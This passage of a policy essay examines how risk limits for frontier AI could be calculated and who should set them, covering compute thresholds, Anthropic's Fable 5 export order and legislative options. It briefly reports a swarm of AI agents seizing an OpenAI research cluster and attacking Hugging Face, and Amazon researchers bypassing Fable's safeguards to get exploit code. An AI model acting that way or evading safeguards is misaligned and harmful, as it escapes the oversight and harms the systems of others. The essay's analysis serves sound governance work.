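In the last row, the safeguards alone keep the risk low enough, so the calculation sets no limit on capability. This is the argument for raising a limit as developers prove their safeguards. A supporter of a fixed limit can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that anyone could show that safeguards against a superintelligence fail only once in 5,000 attempts.

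The regulator then has to turn the chance of success into something testers can measure. Ruling out a success rate much above 1% takes about 300 failed attacks in a row, and ruling out one much above 0.1% takes about 3,000. A developer with weaker safeguards would have to meet a stricter limit, so it would need more tests to show that it had met it. Nobody can run a full trial of a biological attack, so testers would have to measure the steps separately and estimate how the results combine.

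The 2% also has to be the chance that a determined attacker ever gets through. If it is the chance per independent try, an attacker who tries 35 times has a better-than-even chance of getting past the safeguards, and the highest tolerable chance of success drops from 1% to about 0.04%. A second safeguard helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent filters that each miss 20% of attacks together miss 4%, but if the same trick defeats both, they still miss 20%.

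Some attackers would succeed without AI, so Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase in risk that AI causes, measured against a baseline that the rules define in advance. If that baseline includes rivals' models that are just as dangerous, a company can claim that its own model adds almost no risk, and each of its rivals can claim the same.

The tolerance also has to cover the whole industry. If ten developers each impose a separate risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or nearly 10% over a century. American rocket-launch regulators dealt with a similar problem by replacing three separate limits, for debris, toxic gas and blast, with one limit on the total risk. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would then have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies.

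### Missing data and disagreeing experts

For AI, all three inputs to this calculation are mostly guesses, so the result is uncertain. Suppose experts put the chance of a serious attempt between 5% and 50%, and the safeguards' failure rate between 0.2% and 20%. A system with a 1% chance of success then poses a yearly risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, which ranges from 100 times below the regulator's limit to ten times above it.

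How the regulator combines the estimates may matter more than the estimates themselves. If nine experts say 1 in a million and the tenth says 1 in 100, the median is 1 in a million, well below the tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The mean is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the tolerance. The American nuclear regulator chose to use means, so a single high estimate can decide the result. That seems right if the tenth expert has noticed something the others missed, but it lets one careless expert block a project.

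Even nuclear engineers, who have far more data, produce unstable risk estimates. Two nuclear plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, share a design and an owner. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's risk studies, notes that in the original calculations an accident at Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, it was only twice as likely. An error of that size would be enough to move an AI system from one row of the safeguards table to the next.

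Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that one person estimates the chance of acquiring a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it. This makes it harder to aim for a convenient total. But small biases multiply, so if five assessors each estimate half the true probability, the combined estimate is 1/32 of what it should be.

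The calculation is still useful because it shows which number matters most and what evidence would change the answer. If estimates of the safeguards' failure rate range from 0.2% to 20%, the regulator should pay for attacks on the safeguards before it pays for another panel of experts. Near misses, such as the agents' attack on Hugging Face, can also replace some of the guesses with data. But a regulator should not allow a system merely because its estimated risk is slightly below the threshold, since the error in the estimate is much larger than that gap.

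### Harms that cannot be undone

Regulators learned from Three Mile Island because the United States survived the accident and could change its reactors. The case for precaution is strongest for an AI disaster that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to correct the accepted level of risk.

Risk limits from other industries produce strange results when applied to human extinction. HSE's limit on the risk of death for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would allow 800,000 expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. The Dutch nuclear rule is much stricter about large accidents. It permits a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 10 people, and each 100-fold increase in deaths cuts the permitted chance 10,000-fold. For extinction, the limit would be less than 2 in 100 billion trillion a year, and no developer could demonstrate a risk that low.

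When the evidence is uncertain, HSE may concentrate on how bad the harm would be rather than how likely it is, and it believes that society rejects some hazards however unlikely they are. Britain has also banned things that nobody could reliably control. In 1967, it prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns to vapour. This resembles the case for a fixed limit on AI, but industry had safer alternatives to the chemical. A ban on superintelligence would sacrifice less if narrower systems could provide most of the same benefits.

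The case against so much caution is that refusing a risk can also kill people. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year in Britain, but HSE points out that it saves many more by heating homes and running life-support machines. If the American regulator had demanded so much safety that nuclear power became too expensive, utilities might have burned more coal, which kills people every year even without accidents. A regulator that counts only the deaths an AI system might cause would overlook the deaths it might prevent.

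Suppose that delaying a medical AI system for a year would lead to 100,000 deaths. If the worst the system could do was kill 1,000 people, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the delay would do far more harm than good, because it would prevent only 0.1 expected deaths. If the worst outcome was extinction, lowering its probability by just 1 in 80,000 would save as many lives in expectation as the delay lost. That counts only people alive today, and anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction.

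The case for a delay depends on how much risk it would remove, not on the total risk. Supporters therefore need to explain what people would do with the time, and opponents need to show that the benefits depend on the dangerous system. The case for precaution seems stronger for a few severe and irreversible harms, because people can still get most of a delayed benefit later. Regulators have little reason to give up large benefits to prevent ordinary harms, such as bad purchases or faulty advice, because they can compensate the victims and correct the rule.

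### What the public and experts would accept

HSE wrote that experts alone should not make the final judgement about a risk, because that judgement belongs to the people who have to bear the risk. Surveys on AI have so far provided little help with that judgement, since most ask how likely a disaster is, not how much risk people would accept.

The wording of the question also changes the answers considerably. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by a group that campaigns for a pause, includes several surveys of researchers by AI Impacts. In 2022, AI researchers gave an average probability of 14%, and a median of 5%, to "really bad outcomes (such as human extinction)". In 2023, the average ranged from 14% to 19.4% depending on the phrasing. Some researchers in the 2022 survey also estimated the chance of extinction from any future advance in AI, and their median was 5%. Others estimated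 the chance of extinction specifically because people failed to control AI, and their median was 10%, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. In a separate survey of AI safety researchers, answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%.

The public's answers are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. When pollsters asked American adults in 2023 for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction, about half gave a figure above 15%, though the most common answer was around 1%. In an earlier survey that offered words instead of percentages, about two thirds chose "not at all likely". The surveys were not a controlled comparison, but basing a limit on either result would be unwise.

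These estimates are far above what regulators tolerate elsewhere. If a 5% chance of extinction were spread evenly over a century, each person's risk of dying from it would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times HSE's limit for the public. Yet most Americans in the 2023 survey said they worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all. Some may think the benefits justify the risk, and others may not have meant their percentages literally. A majority (58%) also supported a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This shows that they want the risk reduced, but not what level of risk they would accept.

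A more useful survey would describe a specific harm and benefit, and ask people the highest yearly risk of that harm they would accept to get the benefit. It would also have to make small probabilities easy to grasp. Someone who answers in whole percentages can't choose anything between zero and 1%, and 1% a year is 100 times HSE's limit for the public. HSE illustrates small risks with a pound of sugar, which contains about a million grains, so a risk of 1 in a million is the chance of picking out one particular grain.

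## Who should have the authority to set the limit

A survey can show how much risk people would accept, but someone has to turn the answer into a limit, decide which models exceed it and stop companies that ignore it. Developers know the most about the models, but they have the most to gain from a lenient decision. Outside evaluators have less to gain, but they have no authority to give developers orders. Governments have that authority, but they often lack the knowledge and have political interests of their own.

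### Developers

Developers can act quickly on evidence that nobody else has seen. OpenAI announced stricter controls on Astra the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical, which is faster than a legislature could have acted.

The leading developers, however, don't claim the final say. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from his second essay on pacing, Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. Besides being a competitive problem, this makes it harder to set the right limit for a model, because that limit depends partly on what rivals are building, which each company keeps secret.

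Both companies have promised to stop in some circumstances. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI couldn't be built safely. Each company would decide for itself when to stop. Mowshowitz says Amodei's essay doesn't explain how Anthropic would notice that it was wrong. Admitting a mistake would also be extremely expensive, since Anthropic went public in November at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

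Amodei's better argument for voluntary action is that good practices spread. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators. But this works best for practices that attract staff and require little sacrifice. A company has much less reason to copy a limit that would make it lose its lead.

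### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, can see failed tests and unreleased models without sharing in the company's profits. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face shows how useful this arrangement can be.

But evaluators see only what the company lets them see, which so far has been less than its employees can see. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the public still doesn't have the full story of how a swarm of agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. He wants Congress to make the company's staff testify under oath, a power no evaluator has.

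Evaluators have no mandate to decide for everyone else. A furniture maker's accountant can refuse to sign the accounts but can't stop the firm from buying oak. Her refusal matters because a bank might not lend to a firm without signed accounts. A law could give evaluators similar influence by requiring a developer to get either their approval or a regulator's permission to proceed without it. The evaluators would then supply the evidence, and an official who answers to voters would decide.

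If developers choose who evaluates their systems, lenient evaluators will get more work. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. A government could instead assign evaluators at random and charge developers a fee.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a company's board can still release a model after its auditor warns that the model is too dangerous. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

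### Compute thresholds in law

A national government can order a company to stop and punish it for refusing, and voters can replace the government. But most laws on advanced AI so far require companies to disclose risks rather than stay below a limit. This table compares three of these laws with the framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026.

| Law or proposal | What crosses the line | What follows | Who may move the line |
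|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | The developer assesses and reduces systemic risks and reports serious incidents | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer publishes a safety framework and reports critical incidents within 15 days | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's technology department |
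| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same figures as in California | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | The legislature |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research | Outside testing, a risk report every six months and a government power to block the model | Not settled, but with a review at least once a year |

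Anthropic backed Illinois' SB 315 and the other two state measures while it was mainly asking for transparency, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By June it no longer thought transparency was enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

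Neither California nor New York bans a model for exceeding the state's threshold. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that makes more than $500 million a year. The European Commission has more power because it can restrict or recall a model that poses a serious systemic risk.

The EU's lawmakers expected the figure of 10²⁵ to go out of date. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls it an initial threshold and gives better algorithms and hardware as reasons to adjust it. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission must amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It must first consult experts from the member states. Under *Article 97*, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object,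 or six if either asks for more time. The Commission holds this power for renewable five-year periods, and the Parliament or the Council can revoke it at any time (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XI*).

This arrangement lets specialists change a technical number without a new law, while elected politicians keep a veto. The threshold hasn't changed yet, and was still 10²⁵ in the text of 27 July. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Dozens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

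An update could raise or lower the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as companies train larger models if it is to keep identifying the most advanced ones. But if the aim is to catch every model that can do a certain kind of harm, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would match California's and exempt many ordinary models, but it would also exempt a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵. The change is therefore not purely technical, because the Commission first has to decide what the threshold is for.

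In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models, which would mostly avoid this problem. They argue that a threshold based on a model's characteristics goes out of date quickly and that letting a regulator update it may not help much. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies because their risky products change so quickly. However, a small company with one very dangerous model could escape regulation. Anthropic's proposal has the same gap because it applies only to developers that pass a financial threshold as well as the computation threshold.

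Governments within a country can also disagree about who sets the limit. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees about advanced models but would let Congress override the states on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels. Companies would prefer one rule to fifty, but if Congress overrides the states with a weak rule, nobody can correct it until Congress acts again.

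### The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence

The Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence, would give most decisions to a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A board would give it scientific and technical advice. Companies would submit their plans before development and need the department's final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call. The department would also work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

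A department like this would have a clear mandate from Congress and could hire people who understand the models. Casar argues that companies in no other industry make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. The Commerce Department currently tests advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May, CAISI was only a pilot programme with a budget of $15 million, according to Mowshowitz in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

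The drawback is that one department would write the rules, approve the plans and decide which companies may operate. A president would normally nominate its head, so its limits could change with each election. The president's influence matters more because the bill's temporary pause would end only when the department was ready. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with opponents of regulation. Congress could reduce both risks with a deadline for the rules and fixed, staggered terms for the people who approve models.

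### How Washington restricted Fable 5

The US government has already limited an AI model without any of these institutions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards for general use, and only a few trusted partners could use Mythos. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

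The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known, and said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

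Anthropic later tested other models. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports that all eight could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. These are the company's own tests, but they raise a problem for anyone trying to work out what rule Commerce applied. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two possibilities:

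- Under an incremental-risk test, the government restricts a model only if it adds substantially to what an adversary could already do. If Anthropic's results are right, the flaws in Amazon's report didn't justify restricting Fable.
- Under a capability test, the government restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if others have it too. Fable would fail this test, but so would the other eight.

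Hoefer takes the capability test seriously because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The test is also easier to apply than an incremental-risk test, which requires officials to know what every other model in the world can do. He mainly objects that CAISI tests models but the government has published no standard that connects the results to restrictions.

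The legal basis was uncertain too. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government had plausible authority under export law, although nobody had used that law to control access to an AI model. The law most clearly covers a model's weights, but a user who sends Fable a question never receives them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to treat the model's answer as a release of the technology. It also points out that Commerce restricted people from every country by citing a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China. On 23 June, a legal technology company sued over the order.

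Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. Anthropic had also promised to report security risks and coordinate future releases with the government. Cyber Security News (2026) notes that Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

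The episode shows that a government can take a model away from users worldwide within hours, but it is much weaker evidence that the government can choose the right model. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to the selective use of export controls against a disfavoured company. The order may have had nothing to do with the earlier dispute, but without published criteria, Commerce couldn't easily show that. Days before the order, Amodei had asked for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism, but Commerce used a version of that power that lacked the protection.

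### International bodies

National limits don't bind other countries, so supporters of a worldwide limit often want a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States, not the IAEA, decided who may have nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the agency checks whether they keep to it. Its inspectors compare nuclear material with each state's declared stocks, and use seals and cameras to detect removal. In states that have accepted an additional protocol, they can also visit places the government hasn't declared.

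If a state breaks the rules, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't close a plant or punish anyone itself. Its record is mixed. Inspectors confirmed in the 1990s that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons, but North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

The bodies proposed for AI would need more authority than the IAEA. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb. Unlike that figure, the computation needed for a given AI model shrinks every year, so the agency Aguirre proposes would need the power to lower its limit. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would also have to police research.

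The Security Council would be poor at enforcing a limit on AI, because the United States and China can both veto its decisions. Any agency would need both countries to accept findings against themselves, and neither seems close to agreeing to that. In September, Trump told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Alberto recounts that the Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". A limit written in Washington would make that accusation easier to believe, while an agency with Chinese inspectors would worry American developers. An international body could start with a narrower job, such as counting chips, and leave the limit to a treaty.

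### The public and the new Congress

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, gives the public a direct role. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. Its supporters range from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

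The two conditions cover different questions. Scientists can judge whether a method of control works, and the public can decide whether to accept the remaining risk. However, the statement doesn't specify how to measure either condition. If 70% of researchers thought a system was safe and 30% expected a catastrophe, someone would have to decide whether that was a consensus. Someone would also have to decide whose approval counts as the public's. An American referendum would leave out about 96% of the people a global disaster would affect.

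Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans, including nearly 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He adds that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The polls show strong support for some kind of limit, but not whether people would prefer Amodei's waiting period or a permanent ban.

A citizens' assembly could give a more considered answer. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population, let them question experts over several weekends and ask them for recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the abortion law, and about two thirds of voters approved a change in 2018. France's assembly on climate change had less effect, because President Macron dropped or weakened many of its proposals after promising to pass them on unfiltered.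 An assembly on AI could choose an acceptable level of risk, but officials would still have to apply it to each model.

The Congress that Americans elected in November 2026 has the clearest authority to make a national limit, and it takes office in January. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. The votes needed depend on whether the president, who opposes limits, signs the bill:

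| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 40 or fewer |

Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach, but doubts that Congress could override a veto without making the rules too weak to be of much use. In the meantime, Congress could pass popular measures such as protection for whistleblowers, or fund CAISI through a defence bill that a president would find hard to veto. He expects that only another alarming incident would produce enough votes for a real slowdown. Legislators would then be angry and in a hurry, so he wants people to draft good laws now. That seems sensible, since a limit written in the week after a disaster could easily last for decades.

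### The power of whoever sets the limit

Whoever sets the limit gains power over everyone who has to stay below it. If a government banned the public from using models above some level but exempted its own agencies, the most powerful models would still exist, and the government's advantage over its citizens and critics would grow. The US government's control over access to Mythos was a milder case. In May, according to Mowshowitz, the Commerce Department was deciding who could use the most powerful model in the world and fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. On 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while everyone else waited for Fable.

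Companies could also use a limit to protect themselves. HotAir, a conservative site, argues that Amodei's rules would rely on evaluators with close ties to Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement. Its claim that Anthropic and its associates would control these institutions goes far beyond its evidence. But people who work on AI safety often share employers and funders, and a regulator that hired only from that group would have trouble persuading anyone else that its decisions were fair.

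Whether a limit helps established companies depends on its design. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.04% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. Anthropic's proposal exempts most small companies, so most of them would avoid this cost. A fixed limit on capability may even hurt the leading company, because rivals can catch up while it waits. A licence that depends on officials' judgement is more likely to favour established companies, since a large company can afford more lawyers, lend the agency its experts and offer officials jobs later.

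Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would reject any regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Applied strictly, this standard could rule out almost any agency with the power to block a model. Setting no limit also concentrates power, because a few developers then decide for everyone what to build. Legislators can't avoid giving someone power over what gets built, but they can make that power harder to abuse.

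### Dividing the authority

The work of setting the limit could be divided. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk, an expert agency could turn it into a limit, and evaluators whom the agency doesn't control could test the models. To favour one company, someone would have to influence several institutions. The EU already divides the power to change its threshold, but the process takes time. At the rate METR reported in November, models' time horizons would more than triple during a six-month period for objections.

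Published criteria would let outsiders check whether an agency treats similar models alike. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began drafting some with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The criteria would score a method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would have scored low on the first point. The draft could be a useful start, but the companies that the scores will affect shouldn't make the final decision on how to calculate them.

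A right of appeal would protect a company from a mistaken or vindictive order. An independent panel could see secret evidence and rule within days, while the model stayed offline. If only companies can appeal, though, the panel will never correct decisions that are too lenient, so evaluators or state governments should also be able to challenge an approval.

Expiry dates force whoever wants to keep a limit to defend it again. If the Fable order had lapsed after 14 days, Commerce would have had to justify it by 26 June. By filibustering, 41 senators can end a general limit that Congress has to renew, or keep one that lasts until Congress repeals it, even long after it has stopped making sense. An order against a single company should probably expire within weeks, because it is easy to abuse and the company can't vote to repeal it. A limit that protects people from an irreversible disaster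 should stay in force until legislators decide to change it, but they should have to review the evidence by a fixed date.
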